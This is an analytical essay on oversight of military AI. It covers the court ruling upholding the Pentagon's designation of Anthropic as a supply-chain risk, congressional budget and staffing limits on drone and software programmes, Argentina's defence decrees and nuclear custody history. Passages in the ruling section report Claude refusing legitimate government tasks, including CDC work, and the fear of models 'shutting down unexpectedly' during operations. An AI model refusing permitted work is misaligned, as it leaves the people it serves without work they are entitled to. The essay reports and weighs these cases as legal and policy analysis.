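The two statutes are similar but differ on hostile intent. Section 3252 refers to an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system, and section 4713 to "any person" who may "manipulate" one. The majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, for good or bad reasons. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by the technology trade association CCIA, quotes the resulting test as "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" and "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, according to *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report carried by myMotherLode.

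On this reading, the majority still had to explain how Anthropic could manipulate a product that ran on the Pentagon's own systems. Michael's memo had warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed model is static and that the company cannot see, alter or shut it down. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government then abandoned the claim and argued instead about what Anthropic might train into the next version.

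The majority accepted this argument. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution of values and to refuse some tasks outright, such as making biological or nuclear weapons. It could also train a future model to refuse military tasks the company dislikes. Such training changes the product's design, and a refusal denies the user a function, so both parts of the statutory definition are met without sabotage. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

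The majority relied on Claude's refusals of tasks for government users, including staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, and on a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. Lin had given the same incidents little weight. The CDC was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use in conversation with another supplier, and Amodei then confirmed that the company did not object.

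The incidents show that trained refusals can obstruct legitimate government work, but they do not show that Anthropic ever secretly limited a military model. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use. Testing can miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances, so the department's fear had some basis. But the same risk exists with any model whose inner workings the buyer cannot inspect, and the government conceded to Lin that it was no greater with Claude than with other models. Anthropic differed mainly because it had said openly which uses it opposed. That openness may make refusals in those areas more likely, but it also makes them easier to plan for.

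Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, having called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the preceding words, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that Congress meant deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department considers unreasonable.

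National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* argues that a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay could "deny" the government access, and that one that sends out updates could "manipulate" its product. The statute requires the secretary to find that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. But the majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over a review of each system that used Claude, so this requirement may be a weak limit in practice.

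### Did the Pentagon punish speech?

The two courts interpreted different statutes but disagreed directly about the First Amendment. The majority opinion, excerpted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), relied on the timing. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a contract. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons and surveillance, and the department kept negotiating. It acted only after he rejected the clause. The majority concluded that Anthropic lost the business because it refused a contract term, and gave little weight to Hegseth's insults about "virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology".

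The timing does suggest that the refusal set off the dispute, but the refusal explains less well why the government went further than ending the contract. Lin was reviewing Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, neither of which was necessary to remove Claude from military systems. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion. The refusal may explain why the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, and anger at the company's public criticism may explain the broader measures.

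### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later 17 former national security officials supported the request. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and the former national security advisers Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before he signed the formal determination, and called this "conclusion first and justification later", as MeriTalk reports. They also warned that developers would stop building in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation.

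The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026). Such petitions usually fail, but in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December 2026, so the exclusion stands. It covers Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon, but not the rest of the government.

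Michael has maintained his position, telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk because its terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two exceptions in Lin's account of the negotiations. He may have meant Anthropic's standard terms, but the dispute that led to the designation was about the two exceptions.

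### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors, that none had raised Anthropic's concerns, and that they "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He was pressing Anthropic to sign, so his account is not the most reliable evidence of what the other vendors thought. But the eight companies in the May agreements accepted lawful operational use, a term with no separate exception for autonomous weapons or surveillance.

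OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which a leaked memo attributed to Amodei dismissed as "safety theater". Amodei was a rival who had just lost the customer, so his judgment should also be discounted somewhat. A technical safeguard can block a prohibited request without anyone at the company watching, but it will also make mistakes. A contractual limit instead depends on the customer's honesty, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov or enforce its terms by technical means.

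The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also apply to OpenAI. If training a model to refuse tasks can count as manipulation, so could a safety layer that blocks tasks. OpenAI is protected because the Pentagon agreed to the arrangement, but a future secretary might not agree. Companies that accept the all-lawful-uses clause but still train their models to refuse dangerous requests face the same uncertainty.

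Accepting the Pentagon's terms also lost OpenAI some users. Harris and Cho report that people uninstalled ChatGPT in protest at the deal, while Claude became the most popular free app on Apple's American store. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Customers and staff may therefore put some pressure on suppliers, though evidently not enough to stop eight of them from signing.

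### Who may limit use?

The case for executive discretion is that someone must be able to decide quickly in a war, and the president has the legal authority and an electoral mandate. The main difficulty is that requiring uses to be lawful gives little protection where the law has gaps. No statute yet requires a person to approve each target an autonomous weapon attacks. Voters also cannot judge uses that remain secret.

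Supporters of executive discretion can reply that Congress should fill gaps in the law, and that a private company has even less of a mandate to fill them than the president does. This answers the claim that suppliers should decide, but it does not show that the president should be free of further limits. It also depends on Congress knowing what the armed forces are doing. Huntington's warning about subjective control applies because a policy that increases civilian power in general may only increase the power of one civilian. Courts do not fully check that power, since the D.C. Circuit said it owed the department more deference on national security.

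The company that trained a model probably knows best where it fails, and it may refuse to sell for a purpose it considers unsafe. But its managers answer to shareholders, not voters, and their limits could hamper an operation. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility. A commander facing an attack would be unlikely to see it that way, and this is probably the best evidence for the Pentagon's complaint about a supplier veto.

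Anthropic's defenders can answer that a limit written into a contract beforehand gives nobody a veto over a particular operation. The department knows what it is buying and can use another company's model for the excluded tasks. This convincingly defends the company's right to refuse, but a supplier can do little for civilian oversight, because the Pentagon found eight companies that would sign. A supplier's limits would bind the armed forces only if there were no good substitute for its model, and depending on a single supplier would create other problems.

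Few companies could afford to refuse in any case, and a small firm with one large military customer would probably have signed. Anthropic's Pentagon contract, by contrast, was worth at most $200 million over two years, when the company's annualized revenue was about $14 billion. The company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, but it still went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion.

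Congress can set limits that apply to every supplier and to the next president, which neither a contract nor a directive can do. It is also the obvious body to decide whether the surveillance laws are still adequate given what AI can do. But Congress is slow and divided, and the bills that would put such limits into statute have not passed, so the executive decides by default until one does. Supporters of legislation can reply that Congress need not regulate each model, and that the two uses in this dispute are narrow enough for a short law.

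Congress made little use of the power it already had. Section 3252 requires the secretary to tell the relevant committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that left this out, and Lin's ruling refers to Congress's failure to ask for more.

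## Do budget and personnel limits restrain software?

A committee that gets an incomplete letter from the defence secretary can ask for a better one or withhold some funding until he sends it. Legislatures have controlled armies through money for centuries, and Alfonsín's cuts in Argentina showed how much this can damage an army. Software is harder to limit this way, because the armed forces can use a program more without buying more of it.

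### Ways to limit a programme with money

Every appropriation caps spending, and the Pentagon needs the appropriations committees' consent to move larger sums between programmes. It wants more freedom to move money, but in January 2026 congressional negotiators told it to fix its internal procedures first, according to Federal News Network's *Congress pushes back on parts of DoD’s acquisition reform agenda* (2026). They complained that their subcommittees spent much of their time waiting for the department to justify its requests.

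Congress can also refuse a particular transfer. In June the White House wanted to move about $1.5 billion to pay for the E-7 radar aircraft. The House let it shift classified Air Force funds but stopped it from taking money from the Navy, as Novelly (2026) reported in *House, mostly, backs $1.5B White House moves to fund E-7 Wedgetail*.

In Washington, "fencing" means withholding money until a report arrives. A summary by the House Armed Services Committee Democrats describes a provision in this year's defence authorisation bill that would fence the defence secretary's travel budget until he certified that the Pentagon was giving Congress its execute orders, which start military operations. Losing the travel budget would inconvenience the secretary without harming the troops, so Congress can credibly threaten it.

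The same committee's draft would restrict deliveries of unmanned surface vessels until the Navy had a strategy and a plan for operating them, according to Defense Daily's *Appropriators Offer Skepticism On $350B Defense Reconciliation Plan*. Supporters of redirection should like this provision, because the Navy would have to explain the vessels' purpose before receiving them.

Congress also approves some individual contracts, since the services need its permission to sign multiyear weapons contracts. Germany's parliament approves individual contracts much more widely.

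In practice, Congress often uses its power over money to give the Pentagon more than requested. For 2027, the House proposed authorising $1.7 billion more for selected weapons than the regular budget request included, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

### A request for $55 billion

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) tests and buys drones, unmanned boats and the software that coordinates them. It took over Replicator, a programme begun under President Biden to acquire thousands of cheap drones, mainly for the Pacific. The group received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, 2026).

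The real increase is smaller than that. In *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks* (2026), the group's director told senators in March that the group was already using money from outside the regular budget. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the new figure covers "all unmanned efforts", including training and upkeep. Other accounts presumably paid for some of this before. Even so, no earlier American request for autonomous weapons was nearly as large.

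Only $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion was part of a $350 billion package that the Pentagon wanted Congress to pass through reconciliation, a fast-track procedure for bills on spending, taxes and debt. A reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, rather than the 60 of 100 votes that most bills need to get past a filibuster, so a party that narrowly controls both chambers can pass one without the opposition.

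The package also contained $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk. FedScoop reported that budget documents put the cost of the AI Arsenal plan, including its supercomputers, at $29.5 billion. The regular budget included none of the $4.2 billion requested for "sovereign" AI infrastructure, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*.

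Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, told Breaking Defense that reconciliation would give the department more time to commit the money, suited one-off increases, and helped with fast-changing technology. These are real advantages for a buyer of software and drones, but they take some control away from Congress.

In 2025, Republicans used reconciliation to give the Pentagon about $156 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service, parts of the act did not say whether the money was for research, purchases or construction, and the act came without the usual report linking each provision to a budget line. Congress later added a column to its budget tables to show where the Pentagon had put the money, with brackets for sums the department had not yet explained.

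Reconciliation money can also outlast the Congress that approved it, whereas the Pentagon has to request annual appropriations again each year. One Pentagon research office received $500 million from the 2025 act and plans to spend it into fiscal 2029, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hurst*. A new majority could pass a law to take back any unspent money, but the president could veto it.

### How Congress responded

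The House Appropriations Committee approved its defence bill in June by 34 votes to 27, along party lines, and gave DAWG the $1 billion in the regular request. In its report, the committee called the reliance on reconciliation for long-term munitions contracts "risky and uncoordinated", as the Pentagon had announced the contracts before it had the money for them (Breaking Defense, 2026). The criticism applies equally to the drones, since the regular and reconciliation bills have different timetables and go through different committees.

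The Cipher Brief reported that Betty McCollum, the senior Democrat on the defence subcommittee, said she had "no confidence" that the department would answer the committee's questions better in future. The committee's Republican majority also listed problems that the procedure had caused.

A draft published by the Senate Appropriations Committee in November would give DAWG an additional $3 billion in regular funding, according to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. Even if this comes on top of the $1 billion already requested, DAWG would get about 7 per cent of what the Pentagon wanted. The committee would also spread the drone money across the services, which would leave DAWG with less control over it.

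The committee gives its reasons in the *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. It wants more spending on drones, missile defence and munitions, but says that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not achieve this. It calls the Pentagon's plan to start multiyear munitions contracts with one-time money "at best, a contradiction in terms". When Congress misses its deadline and extends the previous year's funding through a continuing resolution, the extension does not cover programmes paid for through reconciliation.

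The committee also objects that the Pentagon had committed only half of the 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. That figure was out of date by November. Hurst reported that the department had committed 97.5 per cent, or $148.5 billion, by the end of September. If both figures are right, the Pentagon committed roughly $70 billion in about three months. The complaint about slowness no longer holds, but the speed raises the question of how carefully anyone checked those contracts.

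The $350 billion package appears to be dead. House Republicans proposed only $60 billion for defence in July, and the Senate had not voted on a reconciliation plan by the midterm elections (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*). Trump and Hegseth were still asking for the full amount in November. On 5 December Russell Vought, the White House budget director, acknowledged that reconciliation would not be the route next year, though he still hoped to reach the same total through "different vehicles" (Defense Daily, *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion Defense*).

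None of the 12 annual spending bills had become law by 30 November either, and the current stopgap expires on 11 December, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits Still*. Representative Joe Courtney, a Democrat, expects another stopgap to run into March, with exceptions for urgent programmes. The White House has requested exceptions for submarines, munitions, a new battleship and missile defence. The law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) does not list DAWG among the main requests.

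Congress has in effect refused most of the money, but few members were trying to restrain autonomous weapons. The Senate committee wants a larger regular drone budget, and the House's $1 billion is more than four times what DAWG got through the regular budget in 2026. The reconciliation package failed because of its cost, a crowded calendar and some Republicans' dislike of the procedure. This shows that Congress can limit such a programme, but it is little evidence of whether Congress would do so because the weapons were dangerous.

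### An illustration with falling costs

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why a budget cut that would hurt a drone programme might hardly affect a software programme. Suppose a programme has a budget of 10, a fixed cost of 1 for things like secure servers and staff, and a cost of *c* per use. It can pay for (10 − 1)/*c* uses, or 9/*c*.

The legislature then halves the budget to 5. The fixed cost is still 1, so the programme can afford 4/*c* uses, a fall of more than half. If the cost per use later drops to a quarter of *c*, the same budget pays for 4 ÷ (*c*/4), or 16/*c*, which is 78 per cent more uses than the programme could afford before the cut.

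A 56 per cent fall in the cost per use would be enough to cancel out the budget cut in the illustration. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given level of performance on AI benchmarks was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. At the median rate, the cut would lose its effect in about 11 weeks, and at the slowest rate in four to five months. The data are almost two years old, and Epoch warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last. But prices would have to fall far more slowly for an ordinary budget cut to restrain use for long.

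These estimates apply to a model of fixed quality. The Pentagon wants the latest models, which usually cost more. AI agents also do far more computing per task than chatbots that answer a single question. If the armed forces always use the best model available, falling prices will improve their software more than they reduce its cost, and a budget cut could restrain its use for longer. Units might respond by switching to a cheaper model that makes more mistakes, which could put civilians on the battlefield at greater risk.

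The fixed cost also matters, because if the legislature keeps the budget at or below 1, the programme cannot run at all, however cheap each use becomes. But once the armed forces have built the system, they have already paid much of that cost. If they had paid all of it, a budget of 5 would cover 5/*c* uses, or 20/*c* after the fall in price. This supports one part of the case for restriction first, since refusing to pay for a system works much better before anyone has built it.

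### What money still limits

Each attack by a one-way drone uses up a drone. The Pentagon says it sent US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, more than 1,300 such drones in 2026, along with over 100 unmanned vessels and 24,000 counter-drone systems. The total cost was $782 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM*. Making twice as many drones would take far more material and factory time, and the same is true of munitions. If the cost of a drone fell by 10 per cent a year, the programme in the illustration would need nearly eight years to recover from a halved budget.

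When reporters asked what would happen without reconciliation funds, Emil Michael said, "We just won't be able to buy as much or move as fast" (Defense Daily, *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*). The article adds that the Pentagon might then favour cheaper autonomous weapons over more sophisticated platforms. A cut to the whole defence budget could therefore increase the share spent on autonomy, so a legislature that wants fewer autonomous weapons has to cut funding for those weapons specifically.

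Data centres also need large sums before they can operate. Refusing the $46 billion would probably slow the training of models on classified data, but it would do less to stop the use of models that suppliers have already trained and can run on approved networks. It could also make the armed forces more dependent on those suppliers, a problem that supporters of executive discretion complained about in the dispute with Anthropic.

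Cost barely limits how many more copies of a program the military can deploy, as Maven's rapid spread this year showed. Commercial licences are cheap by the Pentagon's standards. The 2025 agreements with Anthropic and three other AI companies were worth at most $800 million in total, less than 1.5 per cent of the DAWG request. A defence secretary could find that much in most budgets, although moving it from another programme might need the committees' consent.

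Cancelling a budget does not remove software that the armed forces already have. President Carlos Menem of Argentina had the same problem with drawings and computer code when he ended the Condor II missile program. A commercial supplier can end a subscription, but a model on the government's own servers will keep running as long as someone pays for the electricity.

A better option for software is for Congress to forbid spending on a particular use. In the current dispute over Iran, for example, Senator Tim Kaine and other Democrats want to bar money for offensive operations unless Congress authorises them, while still paying to protect American troops and evacuate civilians. Such a ban applies even to an operation that costs almost nothing, because the operation still needs paid staff and electricity. Congress could therefore also forbid the use of any funds to let a decision-support system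 recommend targets before it has passed a test.

A funding ban is really a legal prohibition inside a budget bill. Congress must pass some spending law every year, so a ban attached to one has a better chance of passing than a standalone bill on military AI, which usually fails. But the ban normally expires with the annual law, and Congress would still have to find out whether the Pentagon was obeying it.

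### Personnel limits

Alfonsín's personnel cuts weakened Argentina's army, which needed people to guard buildings, drive vehicles and fire weapons. Congress sets the size of each U.S. military service every year, which still limits occupying territory, patrolling and other work that machines do badly.

A cap on personnel limits work done with software much less than other work. The Army's AI agent for cyber work cut one task from 100 hours to 15, so the same team could do that task more than six times as often. If Congress halved the team, it could still do the task about three times as often as the full team did before. This is a single result from the Army itself, and most military jobs won't speed up nearly as much. But when the amount of work each person can do changes this quickly, a cap on personnel is a poor guide to how much a unit can do.

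The Pentagon is also trying to reduce the number of people each drone needs. The $100 million contest for drone software is meant to put one operator in charge of many vehicles of different kinds, on land, at sea and in the air. Contestants must show that their software reduces the operator's workload, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. A service that could not recruit more operators would have a strong reason to buy such software. But the evidence so far that personnel limits cause automation is thin, because the department describes the purpose as faster and more flexible command. It would probably want the software even if it had enough operators.

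Staff cuts are the more serious danger because they remove the people who check the software. In January 2026 the appropriators warned that deep cuts to the Pentagon's purchasing workforce could jeopardise Hegseth's own reforms, according to Federal News Network. They were worried about weapons deliveries, but purchasing staff also write contracts and check whether suppliers have met them. Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office create a similar problem.

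Supervision depends on staff, as some rough arithmetic shows. Suppose two people each spent an hour checking every one of the roughly 340 targets a day that American forces struck in Iran. That would take 680 hours of work a day, or 85 people on eight-hour shifts. If the Pentagon halved this staff and the software kept recommending targets at the same rate, each target would get half as much attention. The real numbers are not public, but any fixed number of reviewers will have less time for each target as the software recommends them faster.

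A legislature that wants to use personnel rules should therefore consider minimums as well as maximums. It could require a minimum number of trained reviewers for each command that uses targeting software, or limit how many armed vehicles one person may supervise. Commanders would object that a fixed ratio ignores differences between missions, and the right number would change as the technology improved. Even so, a minimum would limit the pace of operations to what people can check, which a cap on the size of the force does not do.

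### Germany's contract approval rule

Germany's defence ministry needs approval from the Bundestag's budget committee, which includes opposition members, before it signs a contract worth more than 25 million euros. The American appropriations committees usually approve a sum for a programme and let the defence department choose the supplier.

In February 2026 the committee approved the first large orders for loitering munitions, which are drones that can circle an area before diving into a target. The orders went to two German start-ups, Helsing and Stark Defence, and were together worth more than 500 million euros. Helsing says that its HX-2 uses onboard AI to find and re-identify targets even when jamming cuts its radio link, and that a human operator remains responsible for critical decisions. The committee reportedly also lowered the ceiling on what the ministry could order later.

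Such a ceiling is a real limit, because buying more munitions costs more money. Under the American request, by contrast, Congress would have given DAWG tens of billions of dollars before knowing most of the products the money would buy. A committee that sees each large contract can also ask what the weapon does without a radio link and refuse to pay if the answer is unsatisfactory.

But the rule depends on price, which is a poor measure of how dangerous software is. An update that lets an existing munition choose among more kinds of target might cost far less than 25 million euros. A ministry could then change what the weapon does without a new vote, unless the committee's original approval had set conditions on such changes. Cheap licences for decision-support software could also avoid a vote. The American agreements with a ceiling of $200 million would have been large enough to require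 a German-style vote, but the individual awards in the drone software contest might not have been.

The committee's government majority can also approve whatever the minister wants, and its members know more about budgets than about machine learning. Approval also takes time, which matters to a country rearming quickly. A second trigger would fix some of these weaknesses. The ministry would return to the committee when a contract passed 25 million euros or when an update, whatever its cost, gave a weapon a new kind of target. The second trigger would need a clear definition, but it would cover the changes that a price threshold misses.

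### What evidence would settle the question

The next few months could partly test whether budget limits restrain software. If stopgap funding lasts until the end of March, the Pentagon will have gone half a fiscal year without most of the drone money it requested. Congress could then compare how many drones were delivered with how many people use Maven, how much computing they use and how many targets the software recommends each day.

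If deliveries slow while software use keeps growing, that would support the view that money mainly limits hardware. If software use slows as well, computing power or trained staff may be scarcer than the illustration assumes, in which case budgets would restrain software more effectively. This comparison would be imperfect because the Pentagon still has some reconciliation money from 2025, and use of targeting software depends heavily on whether there is a war. A more convincing comparison would be between similar commands, where one lost part of its software budget and another did not.

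For personnel limits, the most useful figures would be how many people check each system's recommendations, how long they spend on each one and how often they reject one. An overseer could then see whether staff cuts lead to fewer recommendations or just to quicker approvals.

Little is public about what each major military software system costs or how it is used. Congress could get this information by withholding part of next year's software money until the Pentagon reports it, with the details of operations in a classified annex.

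## Can the law separate roles when the technology is dual-use?

A legislature that knew exactly what the armed forces did with every program would still have to decide which of those tasks should belong to them. The law has traditionally divided the work in three ways: soldiers defend the country while the police enforce its laws, civilian bodies control the development of some technologies, and one organisation buys the equipment that another uses. Lawmakers drew these lines when an overseer could see a soldier on a street, weigh plutonium in a vault or watch an army take delivery of a tank, but there is much less to see when the technology is software.

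### How Argentina moved the line by decree

Argentina's defence law of 1988 reserves the armed forces for aggression "of external origin". Soprano and Tripolone (2025), in *Qué leyes para qué amenazas*, point out that this wording requires the attack to come from abroad but does not specify who must carry it out. In the debates, the law's supporters and opponents both assumed that only another state's armed forces would count, but they never wrote this into the text. Four presidents have since settled the question by decree.

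Néstor Kirchner issued the first decree in June 2006. It defined external aggression as armed force used "by a State" or in any other way incompatible with the UN Charter. According to elDiarioAR's *La Ley de Soberanía da más poder a las FFAA*, it also barred the defence system from planning, training or gathering intelligence for internal security.

In July 2018, Mauricio Macri removed the words "by a State" from Kirchner's definition, arguing in the recitals of Argentina.gob.ar's *Decreto 683/2018* (2018) that the earlier decree had regulated to excess. A second decree that month allowed the armed forces to support action against drug trafficking, smuggling and terrorism. Alberto Fernández repealed both decrees in June 2020 and restored Kirchner's definition, on the grounds given in Boletín Oficial's *Decreto 571/2020* (2020) that criminal threats are a matter for the police wherever they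 come from.

Javier Milei then went further than Macri. Boletín Oficial's *Decreto 1112/2024* (2024) recognises aggression by terrorist and other transnational organisations, and allows the forces to respond to an external threat wherever it occurs. While protecting themselves and their equipment, soldiers may briefly detain people they catch committing a crime. They may also reinforce the security forces in border zones.

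All four presidents claimed to be applying the same statute, and Soprano and Tripolone think its wording allows both readings. If the statute had included two or three more words when Congress wrote it in 1988, a president would have needed Congress's consent to change how the law separates roles.

In September 2026 Milei sent Congress a bill that would write "state or non-state" threats into the 1988 law itself. It would also let the forces protect critical infrastructure, including health services and the financial system. Many in the armed forces share the bill's general outlook but agree that it does not solve their main problems, which are an insufficient budget, low pay and a crisis in their health scheme, according to De Vedia's *Escepticismo en las Fuerzas Armadas por el proyecto de Milei* (2026). The government scheduled a vote in the lower house for 18 November, according to Infobae's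 *El Gobierno busca aprobar en Diputados la ley de Defensa* (2026). The session failed for lack of a quorum, mainly because of a dispute over the bill's penalties for foreign interference, according to Diario UNO's *Sin quórum a pesar de los cambios en la Ley Malvinas*. The bill does not appear to have passed since. A statute protects whichever definition is written into it first, so if the bill passes, a later president will need a majority in Congress to restore the narrow one.

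The strict decree did not always hold in practice either. President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner's government supported the separation of defence from policing, but from 2011 it gave the armed forces a part in fighting drug trafficking on the northern border. Vitelli (2018), in *Civil-Military Relations and Military Missions in Contemporary Latin America*, attributes this to short-term political calculation by civilians, since the military had not demanded the work.

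Much of that work was surveillance, which made it easier to describe as defence. A radar that can find a foreign warplane can also find a smuggler's aircraft, and the operator does the same job in both cases. The roles separate afterwards, when somebody decides whether to pass the information to the police.

The line is even harder to see in a computer network. Milei's decree extends the forces' main mission to cyberspace, and its recitals name AI among the developments that affect present and future conflicts. Invading troops visibly cross a border, but analysts have to infer where a computer intrusion came from, sometimes weeks later and from evidence they may not be able to publish. They may have to search Argentine networks to do this, so a unit that starts by tracing a foreign attacker could, without leaving its base, end up reading Argentine citizens' records.

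### What the Posse Comitatus Act covers

The United States makes the same distinction in the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878. The Act makes it a crime to use the armed forces "to execute the laws" unless the Constitution or Congress has expressly authorised it. It originally applied only to the Army. Congress added the Air Force in 1956 and the Navy, Marine Corps and Space Force in 2021.

The Posse Comitatus Act has large exceptions. It does not apply to National Guard troops under a state governor's command, and the Insurrection Act lets the president use soldiers against rebellion and some kinds of serious unrest. In September 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that the Trump administration had violated the Posse Comitatus Act in Los Angeles, where troops had set up security perimeters and traffic blockades. The government appealed, but there was little doubt about what the troops had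 done, because people had watched and filmed them.

Congress has been much more permissive about information and equipment. Since 1981 it has explicitly allowed the armed forces to give the police information they collect during normal training and operations. They may also lend equipment and, in some circumstances, provide people to operate it. Pentagon regulations must prevent soldiers from taking a direct part in searches, seizures and arrests.

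Suppose an Army analyst uses image-recognition software to follow a car and sends its location to the police, who arrest the driver. No soldier has searched or arrested anyone, so this may well count as indirect help. But after the occupation of Wounded Knee in 1973, some courts also considered whether military help had pervaded the work of the civilian police. It is plausible that software that chose a police force's suspects every day would fail that test, but nobody can be confident that a court would agree.

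Lending software is also less conspicuous than lending a helicopter, which people nearby can hear and the Army cannot use while it is on loan. The Army can open a software account for a police department and keep its own. If the police buy the same product from the same company, the Posse Comitatus Act does not apply, because it restricts the use of soldiers. The HALO Act's clause on support to other agencies would cover the shared account but not the separate purchase.

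The largest gap concerns data that the armed forces buy. In January 2021 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought commercial location data from smartphones, including phones in the United States. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2018 that the government usually needs a warrant to get a person's detailed location history from a phone company. The agency did not think the ruling applied to data that anyone could buy.

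Searching such data by hand is slow. AI can piece together the movements, contacts and habits of millions of people cheaply enough that searches are no longer limited to a few suspects. Anthropic's objection on surveillance therefore points to a real weakness in the law, which was written on the assumption that following people takes effort.

### The civilian commission that owned the bomb

A more ambitious way to separate roles is to keep the technology in civilian hands. The United States tried this with nuclear weapons. The Army had run the wartime bomb project, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 handed it to the Atomic Energy Commission, five civilians whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The commission owned the country's fissile material, almost all the plants that made it, and the bombs. The armed forces could advise the commission through a liaison committee, but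 they received weapons only if the president ordered the commission to deliver them.

The Atomic Energy Commission made bombs for the armed forces, so the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did more to separate possession of the bombs from their use than to separate civilian work from military work. In July 1948 President Harry Truman refused to give the armed forces custody of the bombs. Early bombs suited this arrangement because the nuclear core was a separate part that a crew inserted before use. The Air Force could store and practise with the casings, which could not produce a nuclear explosion without the cores that the commission kept.

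Custody then passed to the armed forces in stages. Truman released nine cores to the Air Force in April 1951, during the Korean War. President Dwight Eisenhower released many more, and by the end of the 1950s the armed forces held most of the stockpile. Commanders wanted weapons they could use at short notice, and newer designs sealed the core inside the weapon, so civilians could no longer keep it separately. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson gave the armed forces custody of the remaining finished weapons.

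Congress did not have to abolish the commission for this to happen, because the 1946 Act had always allowed the president to order deliveries. As in Argentina, the division of roles changed because the statute left the decision to the executive. But the division lasted for several years, and civilians could check it during that time.

The check relied on accounting. For any store of plutonium,

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

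If a store opens the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30, inspectors should find 90. If they find 88, two kilograms are missing or somebody measured badly. Errors can add up, and in 1996 the US Department of Energy reported a discrepancy of 2.8 tonnes in the 111 tonnes of plutonium that the country had produced or acquired. Still, plutonium is scarce, radioactive and hard to make, so a state would have to hide a large plant to build up a large secret stock.

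The formula does not work for an AI model, because copying a file leaves the original in place. If a store opens with one file, somebody copies it, and the store closes with one file, the missing material is zero, however many copies now exist elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about one terabyte if each is stored in one byte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. Inspectors can compute a digital fingerprint to confirm that a file is the version the owner registered, but they cannot use it to prove that there are no other copies.

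A civilian body could more easily keep custody of the computers. Running a very large model for thousands of people takes specialised chips, buildings and a lot of electricity, all of which inspectors can measure. They would learn roughly how much computing the armed forces do, but not whether it is for logistics or targeting. Smaller models don't need these facilities and can run on a laptop or a drone.

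Congress had another advantage in 1946, because the government already owned most of the nuclear industry. Private companies develop today's leading AI models and sell them mainly to civilians. A commission with the same powers would have to take over or license an entire commercial industry to control one customer, the armed forces, which seems disproportionate.

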